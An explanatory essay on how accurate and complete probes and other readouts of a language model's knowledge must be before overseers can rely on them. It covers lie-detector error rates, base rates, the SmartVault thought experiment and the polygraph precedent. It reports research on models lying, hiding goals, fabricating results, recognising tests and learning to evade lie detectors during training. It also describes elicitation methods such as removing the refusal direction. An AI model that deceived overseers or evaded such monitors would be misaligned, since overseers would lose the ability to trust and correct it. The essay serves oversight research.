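# How reliable readings of an AI model's internal knowledge must be before oversight can rely on them

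## What does it mean to read a model's knowledge from its internals?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers and regulators mostly judge such a model by what it writes, which can mislead them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and that a model trained to please human raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. A model also sometimes gives a false answer even though its network holds the correct information, for instance because a user pressed for that answer.

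Researchers have therefore looked for the information inside the network. A *readout* is any method that reports what a model knows or believes, either by using its internal activity or by training or questioning the model to report it. Current readouts are often right but sometimes wrong, so anyone who wants to base a decision on one has to ask how reliable it must be for that decision. The answer depends first on what the readout measures, which is less obvious than it seems.

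### Activations and probes

When a model processes a sentence, every token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand. These lists are the model's *activations*. They carry a great deal of information about what the model is doing, but as raw numbers they are opaque to a human reader (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

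A *probe*, the most common kind of readout, is a small classifier trained on activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built probes by first using the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" to write true and false sentences, and labelling each one. They ran the sentences through LLaMA-2, a family of openly available models, and saved one layer's activations at the full stop that ends each sentence. They chose the full stop because, when they copied activations from a run on a true sentence into a run on a false one, the copies from around the end of the sentence were among the few that shifted the model's output towards "true".

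The next step is to fit a formula to the saved activations and their labels. The usual choice is logistic regression, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception probes, uses as its baseline:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for the statement, and w is a list with one weight for each number in h. To compute w·h, the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results are added up. The constant b shifts this total. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes about 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until statements labelled true score near 1 and statements labelled false score near 0. To score a new statement, the researcher runs it through the model, takes the activations from the same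 layer and position, and puts them into the formula.

The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and a statement's score depends on how far along that direction its activation lies. Marks and Tegmark found that the simpler method of subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones gives a direction that works about as well.

What the score is supposed to mean depends on the labels. If the probe is trained on honest and dishonest replies instead of true and false statements, the same formula gives a lie detector. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight truth, lie and deception probes, several of which differ mainly in their training examples and the tokens they use. One uses the last token of a bare factual statement, another uses nearly every token of a reply, and another uses the model's "Yes" or "No" answer to a follow-up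 question. The most elaborate probe in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is larger. It is a small neural network that combines activations from many tokens and six layers.

### Readouts of other kinds

*Unsupervised probes* are trained without labels. Burns and colleagues attach "Yes" and then "No" to each question and search for a direction in the model's activations that gives the two resulting statements probabilities adding up to 1. They include a second term in the formula to rule out the useless solution in which both probabilities are 0.5. They hope that few features of a text other than its truth behave this way when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

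*Follow-up questions* don't require a model's activations. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a model up to 48 fixed yes/no questions after a suspected lie, most of them unrelated to the lie, and fed the answers into a logistic regression.

Other methods use *models fine-tuned to report*. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower task. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take in another model's activations and answer plain-language questions about them. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts from many copies of a model, each with a known habit trained into it, and trains one add-on that makes any of the copies describe its own habit. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains a separate "observer" role inside the model under study, rewarding it when its answers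 match what the model's ordinary assistant role does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The descriptions sometimes include false details, such as a king the text never mentions.

### Truth, belief and what a person would say

If a probe gives a statement a score of 0.95, people will naturally read the score to mean that the statement is true, or that the model takes it to be true, but these are different claims.

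Human labels record what people know, which may differ from what the model believes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone with a map can label it false, but the model may never have encountered Bissau in training, in which case it has no belief about where the city is. A probe trained on human labels learns whatever pattern in the activations best reproduces them. Researchers train probes on simple, famous facts because the truth, the model's belief and the human label nearly always agree on them. For the same reason, a probe's success on these facts doesn't show which of the three it detects.

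*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty under pressure, acknowledges that whether language models have beliefs is still debated. As a working standard, it treats an answer as a belief if it stays consistent across related questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues count a model as knowing an answer if it gives that answer under an ordinary prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model says it once an incentive to say otherwise is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. These standards require a stable disposition that an experimenter can test for, but not an inner life.

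If a model has a fact wrong and says the opposite of what it believes, its statement will be true. A truth detector should pass that statement, but a lie detector should flag it. Some evidence suggests that probes trained on true and false statements track what a model believes more than what is true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied such probes to models' own answers and found that the scores predicted when a model would retract an answer, but could differ from whether the answer was correct. If so, these probes are more useful for checking whether a model is honest than whether its answers are right, because they will tend to pass errors that the model believes.

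A probe may also track none of these and respond instead to how likely the text is. "France" is a natural continuation of both "The city of Paris is in" and "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the second sentence false. In Marks and Tegmark's plain city sentences, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigned to the text; in the negated sentences, the correlation was −0.63. A probe trained only on the plain sentences could do well by detecting words that go together, so Marks and Tegmark added the negated ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own truth probes, which carry over well to other datasets, may still respond to coherence or likelihood. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also note that a probe score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is undecided or merely that the probe cannot separate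 the cases.

### The SmartVault

The remaining candidate, what a human would judge to be true, is the hardest to rule out. The standard explanation comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI operates the building's many locks and devices. The core of this AI is a predictor, which takes in a camera's view and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video should get the highest rating.

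Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering. The obvious remedy is to train an add-on, the *reporter*, that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training questions have to come from situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, such as ones in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy and easy to spot.

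Two different kinds of reporter would score perfectly in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representations into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports its location. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters agree on every question that humans can check, but they give different answers when a plan fools the human, and those are the cases where the diamond's owner needs the reporter.

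The translator fits the training data no better than the simulator does. If the labellers make mistakes, the simulator fits better, because it reproduces them. More examples of the same kind do not help, and neither does a higher score on them. Christiano and colleagues then look for a training method that would yield the translator even in the worst case.

The same ambiguity turns up in small experiments, though these use linear probes, which are simpler than the simulator of human judgment in the SmartVault thought experiment. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". A probe trained only on Alice's prompts might learn to find either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to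 say, which are the same on those prompts. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts, where the two differ, shows which it learned. In the middle layers, the probes usually kept to the correct answer. The experimenters could run this test only because they knew the correct answers to Bob's questions, and the owner of the SmartVault has no such answers to check against.

### Counting the errors

Where the right answers are available, which is what researchers mean by having *ground truth*, scoring a readout is a matter of counting. A readout that gives scores needs a *threshold*, the score above which it counts as raising an alarm. Take 1,000 invented conversations, in 20 of which the model lies. The *base rate* of alarm-worthy cases is then 2%. Suppose that at some threshold the counts come out like this:

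| | Model lies | Model does not lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *miss rate* is the share of alarm-worthy cases that raise no alarm, here 2 of 20, or 10%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Papers often call these the false-negative and false-positive rates.

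The share of alarms that are real depends on how common lies are, even though the two error rates do not. Of the 67 alarms in the table, 18 are real, about one in four. With 200 liars among the 1,000 and the same error rates, 180 alarms would be real and 40 would be false.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter setting might cut the false alarms from 49 to 10 but miss 8 lies instead of 2. To compare readouts without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case that should raise an alarm scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction that the readout ranks correctly. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

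The AUROC is convenient, but it leaves out the overseer's choice of threshold. Mallen and colleagues note in a footnote that in practice this choice would depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. Even a readout with a very high AUROC can make a significant number of errors at a given threshold. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, though one of them was lying. Their probe told the denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995, but at the thresholds they had fixed beforehand, it missed 6% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

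### What people want readouts for

Overseers use readouts, or hope to, for four purposes.

Such readings can inform the decision to release a model. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic applied the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. In one transcript, the model could not run code but reported that a strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, and the readout described the passage as fabricated. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns it found pointed to significant misalignment. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, it scored the readouts from 1 to 10 for awareness of being in a test. In 43% of audit transcripts the score was 6 or more, meaning that the awareness seemed to shape something the model did. These figures come from a forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic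 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which complains that the company barely estimated how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Nobody can check such scores directly against the model's beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only test whether the scores rise and fall as expected, for instance when someone rewrites a test to look more realistic.

Another purpose is trusting answers that humans cannot check, which is the SmartVault's problem and so far mostly a research aim.

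Monitoring a model in use is already routine in some places. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to run probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes add very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. They detect a property of the user's request rather than a belief of the model, but the same error rates apply.

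The last purpose is to supply a training signal by rewarding a model when a lie detector classifies its answers as honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that this training can lead a model either to answer honestly or to evade the detector. Some of the evasive answers were false but vaguely worded or partly true, and the detector gave them much lower lie scores.

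## How much error can each kind of oversight decision bear?

How much error an overseer can tolerate depends mostly on whether anyone can repair the harm from a missed lie and on how common lies are. A readout that misses one lie in twenty may therefore be good enough for some purposes but useless for others.

### Mistakes that retraining can correct

Oversight can bear the most error when decisions are *low stakes*, which Paul Christiano defined in 2021 as a setting where no small number of decisions matters much. An overseer then need only care how the system does on average over a long time. If the model starts making a new kind of mistake, its developer can collect examples and retrain it before the mistakes add up to anything serious. This works only if no AI system can corrupt the retraining, or seize control of something important, faster than people can respond.

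*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates Christiano's formal version. Suppose that a system makes T decisions, that each can do at most an amount of damage ρ (rho), and that retraining on a decision takes effect k decisions later. With a perfect training objective, the system's total performance can then fall short of an ideally aligned system's by at most O(ρk√T), meaning a constant times ρk√T. Because the bound grows with the square root of T, making a hundred times as many decisions raises the bound on total loss only tenfold, and the bound on average loss per decision falls to a tenth.

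The bound is useful only if ρk, the most damage the system can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake. It has been proved only for mathematically well-behaved (convex) learning problems, though it is a reasonable expectation for neural networks.

For readouts, the assumption of a perfect training objective matters most, because retraining corrects only the mistakes that somebody notices. If a readout misses 5% of lies at random, the overseer will catch other lies of the same kind, and the retrained model will learn to stop telling them. If the missed 5% are all of one kind, no example of that kind reaches the training data, and the model can go on telling such lies indefinitely. When the stakes of each decision are low, overseers can therefore tolerate a fairly high miss rate, but not a readout that always misses the same kind of lie, because thousands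 of small decisions that nobody understands can together do serious harm.

Developers can partly control the stakes of an error. Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sketch a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their imagined system is an agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, runs for perhaps 12 hours on a question and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The safety case allows the agent to err in a small fraction of cases, provided the developer shows that errors at that rate cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome. A developer whose readout is too weak for a job can sometimes change the job instead, by giving the agent less power to do damage (a smaller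 ρ) or by retraining more often (a smaller k).

### Decisions that one miss can make irreversible

Some decisions leave no time for retraining. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone can keep a copy. A model that controls a company's security systems might disable the monitoring that would have exposed it. In these cases ρ is enormous and k is effectively infinite, so Christiano's bound gives no guarantee. The developer needs to know the probability that this particular model is concealing something dangerous, given that the readout found nothing.

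Bayes' theorem gives the answer, most simply in terms of odds: the probability that something is so, divided by the probability that it is not. If the model is concealing something, the readout comes back clean with a probability equal to its miss rate. If the model is harmless, the readout comes back clean with a probability of 1 minus the false-alarm rate. So:

odds of concealment after a clean reading = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

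Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model conceals a dangerous goal, the readout has a false-alarm rate of 3%, and the developer will accept a remaining risk of 1 in 100,000. A readout that finds no such goal must then lower the odds about a thousandfold, and solving the formula gives a maximum miss rate of 0.096%.

Counting models gives the same result. Among a million such models, 10,000 would be concealing something, and 10 of those would get a clean reading at a miss rate of 0.1%. Of the 990,000 harmless models, 960,300 would also get a clean reading, so about one in every 96,000 models with a clean reading would be dangerous.

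The figure of 1 in 100,000 has to come from the stakes. On average, a release is worthwhile only if the remaining risk, multiplied by the harm of a bad release, is smaller than the benefit of a good one. A developer who insists on 1 in 100,000 is in effect judging the harm to be 100,000 times as large as the benefit. Other judgements give other requirements. With 3% false alarms, the largest bearable miss rates are:

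| Suspicion before the reading | Accepted risk 1 in 1,000 | Accepted risk 1 in 10,000 | Accepted risk 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87% | 0.087% | 0.0087% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.96% | 0.096% |
| 0.1% | no readout needed | 9.7% | 0.97% |

The false-alarm rate hardly affects these numbers. Eliminating false alarms would relax the requirement in the worked example only from 0.096% to 0.099%. False alarms do matter when deciding how to respond to an alarm. With 0.1% misses and 3% false alarms, an alarm raises the probability of concealment from 1% to about 25%. That is ample reason to investigate, but about three in four of the models investigated would not be concealing anything.

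Current readouts have miss rates well above 0.1%. In a favourable test on denials of a hidden goal, the *Telling FIBS* probe had 6% misses and 3% false alarms. At those rates, a clean reading would reduce a 1% suspicion to about 1 in 1,600, which is sixty times the accepted risk in the example. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested several detectors on models trained to lie for the study, and the better of its two activation probes had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.65 could mean 35% misses and 35% false alarms. A clean reading would then multiply the odds by 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, reducing a 1% suspicion to 0.54%. At a stricter threshold with only 1% false alarms, the same balanced accuracy would mean 69% misses, and a clean reading would leave the odds at 70% of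 what they were.

A small error in setting the threshold can have a large effect too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold differently from the published description. When they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%. By the odds rule, a clean reading from that probe cuts the odds that the model is lying by a factor of about four, not the factor of about twenty-five implied by the original figure.

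The rule assumes that the miss rate applies to the kind of concealment the developer fears. Showing that a readout misses as few as 0.1% of cases takes thousands of test cases, but the readout does not have to provide the whole thousandfold reduction if other checks can provide part of it.

The same arithmetic applies to trusting a single answer that nobody can check, and here a high share of correct clean readings can mislead. The 2019 paper *The politics of deceptive borders* examines iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector for EU border crossings. In one of the paper's scenarios, 5% of travellers lie, and the detector catches 74% of them but wrongly flags 24% of the rest. Of the travellers it clears, 98.2% are telling the truth. But 95% of all travellers were telling the truth anyway, so the share of liars falls from 5% overall to 1.8% among those cleared.

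### Looking for one lie in a million answers

Monitoring a model in use involves so many readings that false alarms become the main problem. Suppose a model gives a billion answers, one in a million of which is a lie, and a probe catches 95% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the 1,000 lies, 950 raise an alarm and 50 get through. But 1% of the other answers, about 10 million, also raise an alarm, so only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. A reviewer who took a minute to check each alarm would need about 167,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work.

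Sending every alarm to a reviewer is worthwhile only if catching one lie is worth more than 10,500 reviews. Few overseers would do that many reviews to catch one case of flattery, though they might to catch one case of sabotage. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

AUROC does not change with the base rate, so it does not measure how often an intervention will be justified. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence for which 47.6% of interventions are justified when attacks make up 1% of cases, but only about 8% are justified when attacks make up 0.1%.

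One remedy in the same paper is to check only at important moments, such as before a large money transfer, when attacks are more common and a false alarm does little harm by comparison. A developer could likewise use a probe's most sensitive setting only when an AI agent tries to change access permissions or delete logs.

Whether the 50 missed lies are acceptable again depends on whether their harm can be reversed. If each is a minor deception, the monitor has performed very well, leaving one undetected lie in 20 million answers. But if any of them could be an agent covering up the theft of its own weights, a 5% miss rate leaves 50 chances of a disaster.

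### The polygraph as a precedent

The US Department of Energy faced the same problem when it used polygraphs, which record heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, to screen laboratory staff for spies. At its request, a US National Research Council committee assessed the evidence and published *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). From 57 studies, the committee concluded that polygraphs could tell lies from truth about a specific incident at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested had not trained to beat them. It found very little evidence about screening, where the questions are more general, and expected polygraphs to be less accurate there.

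The committee then imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the same measure as the AUROC, and 0.90 was better than the committee thought a polygraph could achieve in practice. The last column here follows from the committee's figures:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
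|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Set to spare loyal employees | 2 | 8 | 39 | 1 in 1,250 |

Before the test, the chance that a person was disloyal was 1 in 1,000, so passing at the lenient threshold is hardly evidence of loyalty. The test still classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly at that threshold, but a test that passed everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

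But if the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council committee calculated that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per liar caught far more than the threshold or the accuracy does. It added that its conclusions hold for any test of similar accuracy, which would include a probe with an AUROC of 0.90.

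In 2002, a National Academies committee concluded that the polygraph is not accurate enough to justify relying on it for employee screening (*Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening*). Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test for those who test positive, and the polygraph has none. The committee wrote that if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and never be the basis for action against an employee. It also worried that officials with too much faith in the test might relax other precautions, which would make a spy who passed more dangerous than one who had never taken it.

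An appendix to the National Research Council committee's report sets out how an agency could derive a policy from the harm each kind of error does. Falsely accusing a trained employee does more harm than falsely accusing a job applicant, because the agency loses skills it cannot easily replace. The harm done by an undetected spy is the hardest to estimate, since it ranges from almost nothing to enormous. The committee therefore favoured checking which policy holds up across a range of plausible assumptions over computing a single best answer. A developer faces much the same difficulty in estimating the harm of releasing a deceptive model.

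In 2006, the Department of Energy stopped using polygraphs to screen people without specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). The review *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) concluded that research quality had changed little and that the committee's main conclusions still held.

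Unlike spy-catchers, overseers of AI can run a model on the same question thousands of times and build models with known secrets to practise on. But the committee was troubled that serious spies have good reason to learn how to beat the test, and overseers of AI face a version of this problem. A language model can learn to beat a detector without planning to, if its training rewards answers that get past it.

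### When training rewards the misses

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave measured how accurate a detector must be to avoid this outcome. They assembled 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicted facts in the model's instructions. They trained a probe on 5% of the conversations and used it to help label the rest.

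The labels came from a formula that imitated two kinds of reviewer. An expensive reviewer examined whatever the probe flagged and preferred the truth to a flagged lie 88% of the time. A cheap reviewer saw everything else and preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters on these preferences. Cundy (2025) notes in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that the probe affected the models only through the labels and never entered the reward directly.

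They compared two training methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and a second model trained on the reviewers' preferences scores them. In DPO, the model learns only from the fixed pairs of answers, without writing any itself.

With GRPO, a modest change in the probe's miss rate separated mostly honest models from mostly dishonest ones. When the probe missed more than about 25% to 30% of lies, the trained model lied in over 85% of its answers and nearly always evaded the probe. When the probe missed fewer than 20%, the model lied in under 25% of its answers, according to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of its research. The model lied in 8% of its answers in a run where the probe missed 5% of lies, and in 93% in a run where it missed 43%.

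The reviewers' average preferences do not explain such a sharp change. With a 30% miss rate, the labelling formula still favours the truth in about 70% of pairs, so a model that only matched those preferences would lie about 30% of the time. But GRPO lets a model try different answers and reinforces those that score best, which are lies that the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave suggest that when misses are rare, the scoring model has too few examples of undetected lies to learn what they look like. DPO does not let the model try different answers, and the models trained with it lied in under 25% of answers at realistic miss rates.

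KL regularisation, a penalty for straying far from the starting model, also helped. When the detector missed about 30% of lies and the penalty was weak, around 90% of answers were undetected lies. A strong penalty cut the share of lies to about 25%. At one very weak setting, every answer followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". Cundy and Gleave advise developers to use a detector only if it misses fewer than 10% of lies on relevant data, prefer methods like DPO, keep the penalty strong, and hold back a separate monitor from training to check whether the model has adapted.

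Even a much lower miss rate, measured before training, is a poor guide to how often the trained model will deceive its overseers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on models of up to 405 billion parameters. With the probe's threshold set to miss only 1% of lies before training, undetected lies still made up 34% of the answers from a trained 1-billion-parameter model and 14% of those from the largest. The improvement with size is encouraging, since Cundy and Gleave had feared that larger models might learn to exploit rarer misses. However, when the probe's training data differed from the conversations it had to label, keeping misses low could raise the false-alarm rate to impractical levels.

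### A weak hope and a strong one

Cooney and colleagues, who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguish two ambitions for lie detectors. Under the *weak hope*, a detector is one auditing tool among many. It can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than lying specifically, because an auditor will combine it with other evidence. As reasons to settle for this, they note that the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour whatever the model believes, and that a model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to lie about it.

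Under the *strong hope*, a detector would support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is being honest. For example, it could show with at least 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. The most dangerous schemes may require a model to stay aware of its goal across many conversations, so evidence about that belief would be especially valuable. Such evidence could also help distinguish a one-off mistake from an act the model is likely to repeat.

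How hard it is to reach 95% confidence that a model is not concealing anything depends on how suspicious the developer is beforehand. A developer with a 1% suspicion can claim 99% confidence without any readout. A developer with a 50% suspicion, perhaps because the model has already done something alarming, needs a clean reading to lower the probability of concealment to 5%. With a 3% false alarm rate, that requires a miss rate of about 5%. The remaining 5% chance of concealment is still 5,000 times the risk that the developer in the release example would accept.

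Cooney and colleagues think the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods but the weak hope is plausible. Even a probe that misses 35% of lies and flags 35% of honest responses might be good enough for the weak hope. A flag from this probe nearly doubles the odds that the model is lying, which is enough to help an auditor decide which transcripts to read first.

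## How many of the questions that matter must a readout cover?

The error rates discussed so far apply only when someone asks a readout a question and gets an answer. An overseer also needs to know the readout's *coverage*, the share of questions relevant to a decision for which it gives a usable answer. A readout can be right nearly every time it answers and still leave the overseer unaware of a fact that should have changed the decision.

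Suppose a readout covers 95% of the questions that bear on releasing a model, and 99% of its answers are correct. If a single fact is decisive, and the readout is as likely to cover it as any other, the overseer has a 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, chance of learning it and a 6% chance of missing it. Perfect accuracy would reduce the chance of missing it only to 5%. To reduce it to 1%, coverage and accuracy would both have to be about 99.5%. If the decision depends on ten independent facts, the chance of missing at least one is about 46% at the original coverage and accuracy.

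A question can go unanswered because nobody asked it, because the method cannot extract an answer the model knows, or because the method rightly abstains when its evidence is weak. When the method abstains, the overseer can see which question is still open, which isn't the case when nobody asked the question. If the missing 5% are all abstentions and the overseer settles each of them by other means, the only remaining risk is a wrong answer, with a chance of just under 1%.

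### Which questions are enough

Nobody can list every question that might matter about a powerful AI's actions, but Christiano and colleagues argue in their SmartVault report that overseers may not need to. They aim only for *narrow elicitation*, getting answers to questions that people already understand and that would have a clear right answer for anyone who knew what was happening. The AI does not have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases.

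They care most about questions of why things look normal. Suppose a camera shows people living healthy, ordinary lives. The usual explanation is that the people are safe and the camera works. But the picture could look the same if someone had replaced the camera's data, pointed it at a film, hired actors or put tiny computers in control of the people's neurons. A good reporter must distinguish the usual explanation from all of these, but it does not have to describe what happened instead. If someone swaps a chair for an identical one, the reporter fails if it answers that the chair has been there all along. It could acceptably answer that the chair looks the same "by chance", because the overseer would then know that the usual explanation is false.

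One question about whether the usual explanation holds can cover many kinds of tampering, including some that no human has thought of, so a readout needs to cover far fewer questions. A developer deciding whether to release a model could likewise ask what must be true for good test results to mean what they seem to mean, such as that the model tried its best and did not recognise the tests.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can put off the harder questions about what they want. And if it is ever unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. Christiano and colleagues assume that keeping people safe is fairly easy, even while AI systems carry out complicated plans.

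Narrow elicitation also leaves out subtle manipulation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a brilliant marketer who picks a ten-second advert that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their time to making paperclips. Nothing in between looks wrong to the viewer, and narrow elicitation cannot distinguish such a plan from random noise. The paper tentatively suggests asking what the viewer would have concluded after seeing other adverts, since nearly all of those possible viewers would reject the paperclips. It leaves open whether an AI could answer such questions. A developer who worries about slow influence on users therefore needs more coverage than narrow elicitation provides.

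### Knowledge that a method fails to extract

Asking the right question does not help if the method cannot recover the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much more a model's activations reveal than its outputs do in *Inside-Out*. They gave three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on facts that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model mark them against the known answer, and added the correct answer if it was not among the samples.

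The researchers then paired each correct answer with each incorrect one. They measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. It had two correct and four incorrect answers, which made eight pairs. Ranking the answers by how likely the model, Gemma 2, was to generate them put only three pairs in the right order, with "BMW" first at 76%. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true, its responses ranked five pairs correctly. A linear probe on its activations ranked all eight correctly.

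Across all the questions, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best method that used only outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. They don't mean that the models hid 40% of what they knew. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

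This is strong evidence that ordinary questioning misses some of a model's knowledge, but the probe can only rank the answers it is given. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among 1,000 answers generated by the model, accuracy rose from 21.2% under ordinary answering to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when they made sure the correct answer was on the list, but an overseer who does not know the answer cannot add it. Such a probe is therefore more useful for yes/no questions than for open-ended ones.

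Nobody had trained these models to hide the facts, and much larger models have similar trouble with recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also makes some of these facts easier to recall, if the model already produces the right answer occasionally. Better questioning and training can close part of the gap without access to activations.

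Some models also withhold facts because their developers trained them to. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that refuse to answer or give false answers when asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They wrote 960 questions with a model's help, picked 100 that drew especially inaccurate answers, and kept 90 of these for the final test. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, generated more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include, and another model checked those facts.

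The researchers collected ten answers to each question with each method. They counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. The table gives the share of facts recovered from two Qwen3 models:

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask normally | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Let the model write the user's next message | 53.6% | 18.4% |
| Instruct the model to be honest | 76.1% | 26.9% |
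| Fine-tune it on honest answers about other subjects | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Write the start of its answer | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Push its activations in a "truthful" direction | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Have it continue a transcript featuring an "Unbiased AI" | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Remove the direction in its activations linked to refusal | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Show it 16 truthful answers to other questions first | 85.9% | 49.7% |

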